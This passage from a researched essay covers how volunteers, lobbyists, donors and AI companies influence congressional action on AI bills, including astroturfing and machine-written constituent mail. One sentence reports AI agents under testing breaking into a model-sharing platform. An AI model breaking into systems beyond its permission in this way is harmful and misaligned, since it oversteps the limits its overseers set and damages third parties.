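The group had found many of its supporters through advertising. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used data from Google and Meta to estimate that the recruitment advertisements had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by early March, or roughly a dollar per supporter. The advertisements asked people to help the American industry "beat China" and to leave their contact details. One said that Congress must act now, which someone who wanted strict regulation might have signed. But the group's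 template letter asked legislators to clear away unnecessary regulations. The supporters appear to be real people, but their presence on the list is weak evidence of what they want.

The group can afford to make its supporters more active. It had about $50 million in August, when it announced a pro-data-centre campaign of advertising and "grassroots engagement", starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Transformer compares the group to Stand With Crypto, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. Stand With Crypto set up local chapters whose members called and wrote to Congress, and it made at least four visits to the Capitol. Since an industry can organise visits as well as emails, an office that relies on effort as a signal will also have to find out who paid for the visit.

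Several child safety groups and individuals joined the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition without realising that OpenAI was its biggest funder, according to a San Francisco Standard investigation that Gizmodo summarises. The coalition's website and its messages to the groups had not mentioned OpenAI. OpenAI had publicly announced its support for the policy with Common Sense Media (2026) in January, but a legislator who saw only the coalition's name could have taken it for a group of parents with no connection to the industry. In June, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that groups working on AI should be honest about whom they represent and avoid astroturfing.

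#### Is AI safety advocacy donor-funded too?

Opponents can make a similar charge against the safety side, and it is partly true. Public First Action has described its work as a fight against "Big Tech", although Transformer points out that its only disclosed donor was Anthropic. The Texas Tribune (2026) described the spending by Public First Action and Leading the Future in Texas as a clash between "outside influences". PauseAI US has staff paid from donations. ControlAI also organises people's messages to Congress, much as Build American AI does with its list.

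Other versions of the charge are about foreign money. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Foreign cash is sabotaging America in AI race against China* (2026) alleges that overseas donors fund the groups opposing data centres. In July the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) wrote to the Justice Department about foreign-linked influence on American debates over AI, pointing to Chinese and Russian state media that opposed new AI infrastructure and export controls. Both concern the dispute over building AI in America, and neither is evidence about volunteers who ask for safety testing. An assistant who has read about such claims may still raise them in a meeting.

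Volunteers can reply that donors fund the organisation, not them. They get no fee, lose no income if the bill fails, and many held their opinion before they joined. This is a good defence of their own motives but a weaker defence of the campaign, because donors can influence which bills the organisation works on, which districts it recruits in and what its scripts contain. An office could reasonably believe that a volunteer is sincere and still treat the request as the organisation's.

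A useful test of any campaign is whether its participants understand the request and would make some effort for it unpaid. A volunteer can pass this test in a half-hour meeting by answering questions the script did not cover, but a legislator can't judge either point from a name on a mailing list. If volunteers say at the start who trained them and who funds the group, opponents also have less to reveal later.

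### Letters that no constituent wrote

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would notice if AI wrote their mail. As they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, students wrote letters from the left and the right on six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing. The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on these letters and had it write more. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators and counted the replies.

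Legislators answered 17.3 per cent of letters written by people and 15.4 per cent of those written by AI, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. The response rates were almost the same for letters on gun control and health policy. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the rate for AI-written letters was lower by up to four percentage points.

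With so many emails, the overall gap is probably not due to chance, which suggests that some offices reacted to something in the emails GPT-3 wrote. In one, for example, a "Rebecca Johnson" claimed to be a single father. But GPT-3 was far weaker than the models anyone can use in 2026, and a current model would make few such mistakes. A reply is also an imperfect measure of belief, because an office may answer an email it suspects or send everyone the same text.

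Fake submissions are harder to catch now that a language model can word every message differently. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its internet rules, including seven million that one college student submitted with an automated script. The copying was obvious because only 6 per cent of the comments were unique.

A more recent case involved the South Coast Air Quality Management District, a regulator in Southern California. In June 2025, its board received more than 20,000 comments opposing proposed rules to phase out gas appliances. The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy, Government Technology reports. According to Canary Media, a public affairs consultant with ties to industry had hired the company. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

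The agency later contacted about 175 of the senders to ask whether they had written to it. Five answered, and three said they had not, according to Planning Magazine. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false, and the agency did not establish that AI had written them. But one changed vote would have tied the board, so even a modest effect could have mattered.

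Most machine-written submissions probably come from real people. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* describes a study of 84 cases, across eleven jurisdictions, in which AI had increased the number of submissions to governments. In nearly nine out of ten, a person had a model draft the text and then sent it. Such a letter may express the sender's opinion well, and may come from someone who would have struggled to write it alone, but it no longer shows that the sender spent an evening on it. In the invented example above, if a personal letter becomes as easy to send as a form email, the share of letter writers who care strongly could fall from 75 per cent to 24.

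AI is already affecting Congress's own work. Requests to the House's bill-drafting office rose by 72 per cent in the first sixty days of the current Congress, and its lawyers say that cleaning up text that members' staff drafted with AI can take longer than starting afresh. RadicalxChange expects constituents' mail to be affected next but gives no count of machine-written letters to members. Ward, the director of the House Digital Service, testified that AI already helps offices draft form replies and could later sort the mail. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some staff were using it for sorting by August 2026.

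These changes should make a visit more valuable relative to a letter, because a language model can't yet sit in an office and answer an aide's questions as a resident of the district. They also disadvantage people who can't visit. RadicalxChange, which works on democratic reform, would rather have offices use software to find positions shared by people who otherwise disagree. The software would count ten thousand letters making the same point as one view from one group. Volunteers would then gain little from sending more copies of PauseAI's script, but a good deal from finding a union member, a pastor and a small-business owner who each want AI regulated for their own reasons.

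## Who gets a meeting, and with whom?

In a 2013 experiment on 191 House offices, groups of constituents who asked for a meeting got one slightly less than half the time, usually with a legislative assistant or district staffer. Groups that said their members donated to campaigns got meetings about as often but were much more likely to see the legislator or chief of staff. The evidence about professional lobbyists is weaker, because most of it comes from congressional staff describing their own habits.

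Members of Congress grant access to reduce their uncertainty about policies and elections, according to *Citizen and lobbyist access to Members of Congress*, so they give it to people who seem useful. Visitors can offer votes, campaign contributions, expertise or public credibility. Volunteers mostly offer votes and credibility, while a company's lobbyist can offer expertise and sometimes money, so an office has reasons to see both.

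### What congressional staff say

The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonpartisan nonprofit, trains congressional offices and teaches citizens to lobby them. In several surveys, it has asked congressional staff how much various kinds of contact would influence an undecided legislator. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017) reports that in 2015, 94 per cent said a visit from constituents would have some or a lot of influence, and 83 per cent said the same of a visit from a lobbyist.

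The Foundation's training slides, *How to Hug a Porcupine*, contain a starker comparison, in which 54 per cent of staff said constituents' visits would have "a lot" of influence and 7 per cent said the same of a lobbyist's visit. These two figures very probably come from the 2015 survey. The slide gives no year and the presentation mixes results from different surveys, but its full chart of what might influence an undecided legislator matches the 2015 results almost exactly. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011) reports a similar gap for 2010.

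| | 2010 survey | 2015 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who responded to the survey | 260 | 233 |
| Staff who answered this question | 194 | 190–192 |
| Constituents' visit: some or a lot of influence | 97% | 94% |
| Constituents' visit: a lot | 46% | 54% |
| Lobbyist's visit: some or a lot of influence | 82% | 83% |
| Lobbyist's visit: a lot | 8% | 7% |

In 2004, when 282 staff responded, 99 per cent said that a constituent's visit would have at least some influence.

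In 2015, the gap between constituents and lobbyists was 47 percentage points counting only staff who answered "a lot", and 11 points when those who answered "some" are included. About 103 people chose "a lot" for constituents and about 13 chose it for lobbyists. Another 76 per cent expected a lobbyist's visit to have some influence, so few staff thought it would have none. Staff were also rating a single visit, whereas a company can send its lobbyists back many times, and lobbyists do much besides visiting.

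Constituents and lobbyists are less distinct than they appear in the table. In 2015, 94 per cent of staff expected people who represent constituents to have some or a lot of influence, the same share as for constituents themselves. A trade association's lobbyist may fit that description if the association has members in the district. According to the training slides, 81 per cent of staff considered the position of key groups with constituents in the district very important when they recommended a vote or a cosponsorship.

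Staff seem to prefer constituents when they decide whom to see. Roll Call's *Report Outlines Constituent Meeting Do’s and Don’ts* describes another of the Foundation's reports, based on nearly 450 survey responses from 2010 to 2013. Asked who should request a meeting, 64 per cent of staff preferred a constituent, 7 per cent preferred the Washington representative of a group with constituents as members, and nearly 30 per cent had no preference. One House scheduler wrote that constituents "take top priority over any other type of request".

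Fitch and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion than the percentages might suggest. They say that citizens cannot replace lobbyists, who understand the legislative process and the details of policy. They also distinguish the many small decisions a legislator makes each week, such as whether to cosponsor a bill, from the few prominent ones that could affect the next election and depend on many other factors. A volunteer who asks a member to cosponsor a bill on AI testing is closer to the situation they studied than one who asks for a vote against party leaders on a major bill.

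### Why the surveys may flatter constituents

Staff have a reason to say that constituents matter, because saying otherwise would mean admitting that their office neglects its job. Some of their other answers also look suspiciously flattering. According to the training slides, only 21 per cent called the position of their party's congressional leaders very important when recommending a vote or cosponsorship, although many votes in Congress divide along party lines. The figure may be low partly because leaders take no position on most requests to cosponsor.

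The surveys cannot show how constituents compare with donors, because the Foundation chose not to ask about campaign contributions. Fitch and colleagues explain that offices keep official work separate from campaigns, that most of the staff surveyed do not work on re-election, and that donors seldom come up in policy meetings. The claim about staff roles may not hold for the most senior staff, since Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues report that many chiefs of staff also manage the member's campaigns and lead fundraising.

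Few staff answer such surveys, and those who do may not be typical. The Foundation invited every House chief of staff to take part in 2010, and about 54 did, or roughly one in eight. "Mail staff", who research, write or process replies to constituents, made up 41 per cent of the House respondents, and they may rate constituents' influence more highly than their colleagues do.

The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) shows how hard it has become to get congressional staff to answer surveys. The Foundation invited more than 2,700 senior staff in late 2023, and about 5 per cent (138) took part. That survey covered civility, capacity and how well Congress functions, so the 2015 results on visits appear to be the latest. They predate the pandemic, the move to online meetings and nearly all lobbying about frontier AI.

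The Foundation also has a financial interest in finding that trained constituents can sway Congress, because it sells advocacy groups subscriptions to a research and training programme. The American Society of Association Executives helped pay for the 2017 report, and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, helped pay for the 2011 one. This doesn't mean the Foundation altered its results, and it published some that advocacy groups would not welcome. In 2015, for example, 47 per cent of staff believed that most identical form messages were sent in people's names without their knowledge or approval. But the 2017 report overstates the findings when it says the research "proves" that citizens' voices make a difference, because the research shows only that the staff who replied think so.

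The surveys are more useful for showing where constituents fall short. In 2015, 91 per cent of staff said it would help if a message explained how a bill would affect the district or state, but only 9 per cent said they often received that information. The Congressional Management Foundation reports that only 12 per cent of staff described the typical constituent they met as "very prepared". After local food bank workers completed 40 hours of the Foundation's training over four months, 97 per cent of the staff who met them called them very prepared. The comparison involves only about 60 staff, and the Foundation was evaluating its own course, but a committed volunteer could realistically spend 40 hours on training.

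Local effects are easier to describe for food aid than for AI. A food bank can say how many families in the district would lose benefits, but a volunteer who wants an international treaty on superintelligence would have trouble saying what it would do for Pittsburgh in particular.

### The experiment with campaign donors

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman observed how offices behaved rather than asking them about it. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal organisation with about 3.5 million members, which wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked to meet every House member of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. The researchers dropped one office because of a misdirected email, leaving 191.

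In each district, CREDO found about a dozen members who had given to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three, matching the legislators on ideology, years in Congress, environmental voting record and other characteristics. They randomly picked one office in each group to be told that the visitors were donors. An organiser then emailed every office's scheduler to ask for a half-hour meeting, in person at the district office or by phone, with the legislator or, failing that, a member of staff.

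The emails were identical except for a few words. One version asked for a meeting with "local campaign donors" and the other with "local constituents". The visitors were local donors in both cases, so both descriptions were accurate. Neither version said that the visitors had given money to the legislator receiving the email. If an office did not reply, the organiser sent only one more email.

Before looking at any results, the researchers ranked the people an office might send to a meeting by seniority. The table shows numbers of offices, calculated from their percentages.

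| Most senior person offered | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator | 3 | 5 |
| Chief of staff | 0 | 3 |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 4 | 4 |
| Washington legislative assistant or district director | 32 | 12 |
| Other district staff | 16 | 7 |
| No meeting | 72 | 33 |

The legislator or chief of staff met with three of the 127 groups described as constituents (2.4 per cent) and eight of the 64 described as donors (12.5 per cent). If the label had made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about six times in a thousand.

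So few meetings took place at the top that the size of the advantage is uncertain. Three and eight meetings are consistent with a true gap of between about 2 and 20 percentage points. The evidence for meetings with the legislator in person is even weaker, since a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about seven times in a hundred.

Describing a group as donors did not clearly help it get a meeting of any kind. Offices offered one to 43 per cent of the groups described as constituents and 48 per cent of those described as donors, a difference that chance could easily explain. (One sentence in the paper gives 57 and 52 per cent, but those are the shares that got no meeting. The total of 86 meetings reported by TIME agrees with the table.) The two-email limit probably kept both figures down. An ordinary volunteer group could also telephone or visit the office. CREDO did neither,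 so that its staff could not treat the two sets of offices differently.

#### What the donor result means for volunteers

The experiment supports the advice that volunteers should expect to meet staff. Of the 55 constituent groups that got a meeting, 32 met a legislative assistant or district director, seven met someone more senior, and 16 met more junior district staff, who seldom work on policy. A legislative assistant can still bring a request to the member, but a chief of staff can do so with less competition from other issues.

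Kalla and Broockman's study doesn't show how volunteers compare with professional lobbyists, or how much being a constituent helps, because every request was for a meeting with local residents. Kalla and Broockman expected donors' advantage in getting meetings to be at least as large for wealthy people who make large donations and know the legislator personally. That seems likely, and it would apply to the AI executives and investors who have given millions to political committees, but the researchers did not test it.

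They also did not establish why donors did better. Offices may have hoped for contributions, or assumed that donors knew more about policy, cared more about the bill or spoke for other party activists. The word "donors" could also have made the organisation itself seem more serious. Whatever the reason, a group without donors cannot use that label to get meetings.

One chief of staff quoted by Roll Call advised visitors never to mention contributions, because doing so is against the rules and implies that the member is for sale. Yet offices sent more senior people when a meeting request mentioned contributions. This conflict is a good reason to trust evidence of how offices behave over surveys. Advertising donations would still be risky for volunteers, since an office that took offence could refuse to deal with them again.

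### A scheduling exercise with a different result

In an earlier experiment, run in Washington in the autumn of 1996, Chin, Bond and Geva had 69 congressional staff simulate how an office schedules meetings (*A Foot in the Door*, 2000). Requests from constituents were significantly more likely to get access than other requests. A link to a political action committee (PAC), which collects contributions and gives them to candidates, did not significantly improve the chance of getting access.

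The Dish's *Can Money Buy A Congressman's Love?* (2014) reports that the political scientist Jennifer Victor cited this study when Kalla and Broockman first released their results. Victor also pointed to later work by Chin, which found that staff base their decisions on the specific group and constituents. Another of Victor's objections was that no peer-reviewed journal had published the donor experiment, but the *American Journal of Political Science* later did.

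The two studies differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement:

- Staff in the 1996 exercise knew that they were taking part in one. They could favour constituents over a PAC without giving up any real time or money. The offices CREDO contacted thought they were handling an ordinary request, which they were.
- The exercise varied whether the people asking were constituents. In the donor experiment they always were, so it tested what money adds for people who already have a local connection.
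- A PAC is an organisation with a known interest, while CREDO's donors were individuals who lived nearby. An office might be wary of a PAC and still want to please local donors.
- The exercise tested whether a request would succeed. The clearest result in the donor experiment concerned the seniority of the person whom the office sent.

The studies agree fairly well on whether money helps a group get a meeting at all, since CREDO's donors were not significantly more likely than its constituents to get some kind of meeting. The study of 69 staff found no PAC effect, but that is weak evidence that money has no effect. If the researchers divided the staff evenly among the four combinations of constituent and PAC, each group had only about 17 people, too few to detect a moderate difference reliably.

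The experiments suggest that an address in the district helps people get a meeting and that money helps them meet someone more senior. The finding about addresses depends on a thirty-year-old simulation, although it fits what schedulers say.

### How offices look for opinions themselves

Some people get access to congressional offices without asking for it, and comparing how offices answer requests misses this. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, whose 2016 survey found that staff often misjudge local opinion, later interviewed 18 senior congressional staff between August and October 2017. Thirteen were chiefs of staff, and 15 of the 18 worked in the House. The staff described how their offices handle incoming messages and how they seek out people who have not contacted them.

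Offices rarely poll their constituents on policy, and one chief of staff said there was no money for it. Instead, they rely on databases of calls, letters and emails. Staff label each message by subject and position, and many offices screen out messages from non-constituents. Before a vote or a speech, they can count how many people have contacted them on each side.

During the attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, one congressional office sorted its messages by whether the sender wanted to keep the law, thought the repeal bill didn't go far enough, or supported the bill. The office concluded that most of the constituents who contacted it opposed the bill. This is better than guessing, but it measures only the opinions of people who contact Congress.

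Staff told the researchers that they pay little attention to mass email campaigns. One office answered a form email, and the constituent replied that they had never written. In the House, advocacy groups' mass emails arrive through a separate channel, which the Congressional Management Foundation helped develop. The channel was meant to help offices sort these messages, but it may also have made them easier to ignore.

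The 2016 survey's experiment with imaginary letters supports the same conclusion. It varied who sent the letters, how many there were, and how similar they were. On a four-point scale, staff were about half a point less likely to mention similarly worded letters to the member, and gave them about half a point less weight in their advice. Staff gave twenty letters about half a point more weight than two. They gave two hundred only slightly more weight than twenty, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

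If these rough numbers are right, a small local group could get a good part of the benefit of a large campaign by having twenty people write in their own words. A company or national organisation would gain less from generating thousands of identical emails than you would expect from the volume.

On most issues, however, offices hear almost nothing from constituents, so staff seek out opinions themselves. The researchers call this "provoked petitioning". Staff identify "stakeholders", a term interviewees used often, and ask them what a proposal would do. One chief of staff defined stakeholders as the people "who are actually living under the law". For an education bill, an office might call teachers' unions, school administrators and the state government. One legislative director whose office wanted to write a bill affecting an industry first asked firms in that industry what the bill could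 contain.

An office that followed the same practice with an AI bill would call the AI companies. Their lobbyists would then have a say in the draft without requesting a meeting, and this would not count as access in any of the surveys or experiments on meeting requests. The office has a legitimate reason to call, because the companies know what compliance would involve. But the people who might be harmed by a powerful AI system are harder to identify than the firms that would have to test it, and the office has no obvious contact for them.

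Staff count some individuals as stakeholders, including constituents who believe a policy may affect them. In one case, a single constituent wrote a letter complaining about a change in federal law. The office assigned someone to ask around and found growing opposition across the country, which confirmed that the problem was real. The member then introduced a bill to reverse the change.

District staff also look for opinions at meetings of Rotary clubs, county boards and chambers of commerce, and report what people there are talking about. One chief of staff admitted that the regulars at these meetings are unrepresentative, but thought they might matter more than the district's other 719,000 residents because their neighbours rely on them for political information. AI volunteers could reach the same staff by joining these groups and asking questions at their meetings, without making an appointment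 or mentioning a national campaign.

When staff need advice, they return to people they trust. Several chiefs of staff used that word about the groups they consult. Such relationships take time to build, which gives established interest groups an advantage. A volunteer group can reduce that advantage only slowly, by being accurate over many months, as the Pittsburgh organiser tries to be. Lobbyists who once worked in Congress may already have that trust when they are hired.

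The interviews establish that some offices routinely seek out companies rather than citizens, including when they write bills. They can't show how often offices do this, because the researchers found some of the 18 interviewees through their earlier survey and others through referrals, and the Republicans among them worked for members more conservative than the party's average.

### From a meeting to a vote

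The donor experiment could not show whether meetings lead to votes. The House never voted on the chemical bill, and only nine legislators cosponsored it during the study, in equal proportions among the offices told about donors and those told about constituents. Experiments in state legislatures provide better evidence that contact from citizens can affect votes. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Bergan randomly assigned New Hampshire legislators to receive emails from a grassroots campaign and estimated that the emails raised support by roughly 20 percentage points. Bergan and Cole's *Call Your Legislator* (2015) tested phone calls from constituents in Michigan and estimated an effect of about 12 points. Either effect would be large enough to decide a close vote. But New Hampshire's representatives have no personal staff, so an email can reach them directly, while a member of Congress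 may see only a count of messages in a database.

*Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. Expert information from the lobbyists had no detectable effect. The same kind of information changed legislators' positions when it came from a nonpartisan member of the legislature's staff, who also had more influence than a passionate citizen advocate. A volunteer with a sound technical argument may therefore do better to convince the staff whom legislators already trust than to wait for a meeting with the legislator.

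## How do offices use volunteers and lobbyists on AI bills?

Congressional offices mostly use volunteers to judge how much constituents care about AI. They use lobbyists and policy specialists as extra staff to explain bills, draft them and count the votes for them. A bill needs both kinds of help. AI companies can supply plenty of specialist help, so volunteers achieve most when their own side also has specialists who can do this work.

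### What an office needs as a bill advances

An office first needs a reason to spend time on AI. When the founder of the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition had a first meeting with a congressional office in 2026, the staffer was already worried about extinction and had been urging the member to take the risk more seriously. The member had repeatedly answered that he needed evidence that his constituents considered it a top priority. A group of local organisations can supply some of that evidence, unlike a lobbyist from outside the district. But a few organisations cannot show that a whole district considers AI a top priority, and the polls suggest that most districts don't.

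Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, including requests for tours. That averages about 150,000 per member. A few volunteers would go unnoticed in that total, but they can stand out on a subject that draws little mail. A former legislative fellow writes in Stanford REAP's *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy* that public input "genuinely shifts priorities", though this is one person's impression from one summer.

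The office then needs facts that staff can absorb quickly. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for mandatory AI safety rules from 2023 to 2025, and estimated how long a typical staffer can spend on one proposal:

1. A staffer who works overtime has about 3,000 hours a year.
2. Six policy areas leave 500 hours for each, including technology.
3. Twenty topics within technology leave 25 hours for AI.
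4. Twenty-five competing AI proposals leave one hour for each.

Interruptions might cut that hour to 20 or 30 minutes. These numbers are guesses, and staff don't divide their time evenly, since a bill the member sponsors can take weeks. But if the estimate is roughly right, a half-hour meeting with a volunteer takes all the staff time an ordinary proposal gets in a year. If the volunteer spends the meeting on a general introduction to AI, no time is left for the bill.

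An office that decides to act on AI needs a draft bill. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss the 50 to 70 meetings Orpheus had with congressional staff in May and June 2023 while working with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Orpheus wanted a licensing system for advanced AI and had written a paper of more than twenty pages. Many staffers asked instead for draft legislation, which Orpheus didn't have. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing an AI bill or helping to lead one, and those offices could have used a draft immediately.

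In April 2024, CAIP published a model bill that would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a new government office block a system's release if the audit was inadequate. CAIP also suggested changes to bills that offices were already writing. Green-Lowe reported that three offices accepted changes, including stronger powers for a safety office and protection for its officials' financial independence. None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe gave this account in an appeal for donations, and outsiders can't easily check how much CAIP changed because it kept the offices' names confidential.

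Sponsors also look for organisations that will endorse a bill publicly. CAIP was the only one listed as a supporter of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on developing customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. The checks were meant to stop terrorists from ordering the material for a weapon designed with AI. A volunteer group could have endorsed the bill too, after reading it and consulting a specialist. Endorsements are among the few things a bill needs at this stage that volunteers can supply almost as easily as professionals.

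As a vote approaches, offices want to know who else supports the bill. One of the questions CAIP heard most often was what another group thought of its proposal, because few offices want to spend effort on a bill that can't pass. A lobbyist who talks to many offices can answer that question and estimate how many votes the bill has. A volunteer usually knows at most one member's position. PauseAI US's local groups could pool what they learn into a rough count, but only if they all ask about the same bill and press for an answer.

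A volunteer who already knows the legislative assistant can also send an email instead of waiting for a meeting. PauseAI tells volunteers to allow four to six weeks to get one, and a committee may finish amending a bill in that time. The Pittsburgh founder had already met the congressional office when, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The founder sent the office good coverage and analysis of the incident, which led to a longer meeting with the legislative assistant who handles AI, and the assistant has welcomed further updates. The member has not yet made a public statement or passed a law as a result, and the relationship involves a single office.

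### The theory of legislative subsidy

Political scientists long explained lobbying in two ways: lobbyists buy votes with campaign contributions, or they persuade legislators with information. Neither explanation accounts well for the fact that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, proposed that lobbyists mainly help friendly legislators do more of what they already want to do. The argument rests on five assumptions:

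1. Legislators have to work to influence policy. Apart from voting, they must write proposals, negotiate and win over colleagues.
2. They have too little time, staff and information for everything they want to do.
3. They care about several policies at once.
4. They care about some of those policies more than others.
5. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues, so they know more about them and have more time for them.

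A lobbyist can advance a policy by doing part of a supportive legislator's work. The lobbyist can provide research, labour or "political intelligence", such as a count of likely votes. This help lets the office do more to act on the legislator's views without changing them.

The form of the help matters because an office that receives finished work on AI can move its own time to other issues. Suppose an office has 40 hours a week for policy work and gives AI a fifth of whatever time it has, which is eight hours. If a lobbyist gives it five hours of finished work on AI, the office in effect has 45 hours, and AI gets nine. Five of those nine come from the lobbyist, so the office has moved four of its own hours to other issues, and AI has gained only one hour.

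Now suppose the lobbyist works one hour on AI for every hour the office does. If the office still spends eight hours, AI gets 16 hours of work. The office may add hours of its own, because each one now achieves twice as much. Hall and Deardorff call this a matching grant and consider it the more realistic model. A lobbyist can write an amendment, but only a legislator can offer it, and the legislator's staff have to work on it first.

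#### Where volunteers fit in the theory

Volunteers mostly affect how much an office cares about an issue. Hall and Deardorff expect a successful grassroots campaign to make strong supporters work harder on the bill. Strong opponents would still vote against it but do less to stop it, to avoid blame for the result. Undecided legislators may change sides.

Suppose volunteers persuade the office in the example to spend 12 hours on AI instead of eight. Without a lobbyist's help, their visit adds four hours of work. If a lobbyist matches the office's hours, it adds eight, because the total rises from 16 to 24. The visit therefore produces twice as much extra work when a specialist is ready to help the staff afterwards. The example also suggests that volunteers shouldn't neglect a representative who already agrees with them but can still do more.

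Professional lobbyists can choose which legislators to help, while volunteers have a claim only on the members who represent them. Hall and Deardorff predict that professionals will favour allies who get the most done, such as committee leaders. Felix De Simone, a paid organiser for PauseAI US, was also free to choose, and sought out members of the relevant committees in both parties when starting work in Washington in 2024.

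The theory is fairly encouraging for AI safety specialists, because it predicts that legislators will meet with like-minded groups that have no votes or money to offer, as long as their information is useful. But Hall and Deardorff warn that such groups don't cancel out the influence of business, which can pay for more research and lobbyists. A safety group that helps one senator write a bill does not reduce the help a company gives to a senator who wants to stop it.

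Hall and Deardorff designed the theory to explain patterns researchers had already found, so its fit with those patterns is only modest evidence for it. It may also apply less well to an issue as new as AI, on which many legislators have no settled view. Hall and Deardorff expect direct persuasion to matter when a legislator's preference is weak, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. Most of the staff Orpheus met in 2023 had no strong views on AI risk, so weak preferences were common. Public votes with uncertain results are rarer, because most bills never reach a vote.

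### Why AI bills make offices depend on outsiders

Few congressional staff understand AI well enough to write rules for it without help. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says staff increasingly come to him because "my boss wants to do something on AI" and the boss has given them no other direction. One draft law on frontier AI, released in June 2026, is nearly 270 pages long.

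Congress once had more technical help of its own. From 1972 until the 1990s, its Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports. Congress closed the office, which by then cost $22 million a year, as part of a push for smaller government. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has since set up a science and technology team of more than 100 people. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that this team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Briefings paid for by companies fill much of the gap.

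Fellowships place a few independent experts in Congress. TechCongress sent 16 fellows to Washington in January (TechCongress, 2026). The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) chose six AI fellows from more than 230 candidates for 2025–26 (Wood, 2025). Congress has 535 members and many committees, so most offices have to work without a fellow.

A single fellow can do much of the work that an office might otherwise accept from a lobbyist. Kiri Wagstaff, who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, interviewed for an AAAS fellowship on 15 August 2023 and flew to Washington 15 days later, according to slides by Wagstaff (2025). In *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work*, Wagstaff describes helping Senator Mark Kelly's office research and draft the Consumers LEARN AI Act, a bill to teach consumers about AI, and then build support for it in both chambers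 and outside Congress. The bill did not become law in that Congress, and its sponsors reintroduced it in the Senate in the next one.

Serena Booth, a computer scientist, advised the Democratic staff of the Senate banking committee. The summary of her talk, *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, shows how specific useful facts can be. A 1974 law on equal access to credit requires lenders to explain why they refuse a loan. Booth argues that this effectively rules out decision systems based on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, although the law never mentions AI. Two of the seven federal financial regulators lack the power to examine technology companies that serve the institutions they oversee. Booth proposes giving that power to one of them, the agency responsible for mortgages.

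A volunteer who asks a senator to "regulate AI" would not alert the committee to either point. But once a specialist has identified the missing power, volunteers could ask for that exact change and explain why it matters to borrowers in the state.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that public demand for AI rules can help the industry, because lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies for it. Volunteers who persuade a member to "do something on AI" but offer nothing further may therefore leave the industry to do the work that follows.

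### What experts say about the companies' methods

Information may give AI companies more influence over policy than donations do, judging by the interviews in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. One expert was working for Congress and another had previously worked there. The researchers did not approach anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

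Interviewers showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI. Experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. In nine, experts mentioned information management, such as withholding facts about an AI system or publicising only its good uses. Only four considered donations and gifts important, but the interviews took place before the AI industry's super PACs existed. These counts don't measure how much effect each method had.

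The former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared arguing with them to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows far better and can always produce more of. A legislative assistant who has only a company's figures is in a similar position. Volunteers can't win such an argument either, but they can keep asking whether the bill would still achieve its purpose after the company's amendment, and get a specialist to check the answer.

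Companies' information can also be true and useful. The same expert recalled a hearing where representatives of a cryptocurrency exchange mixed useful help on preventing crime with points that suited the company. An office may lack the knowledge to tell the two apart. But more knowledge would not necessarily favour the volunteers, because the expert also thought technical staff sometimes make Congress less likely to adopt the most extreme kinds of regulation. An office with its own AI specialist might therefore be better at resisting a company's weak amendment but more sceptical of PauseAI's treaty.

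The staffer then working for Congress said industry lobbied far more than anyone else and that trade associations generally opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts still did not believe that industry had already "captured" American AI policy, meaning that its influence had produced rules that served companies at the public's expense. More of them feared weak rules or no rules than feared strict rules designed to keep out competitors.

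The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes a later study of news articles that found 27 patterns of corporate influence. The study is weaker evidence about legislative offices because reporters seldom hear what lobbyists and legislative assistants say to each other.

### How far to trust reports of good meetings

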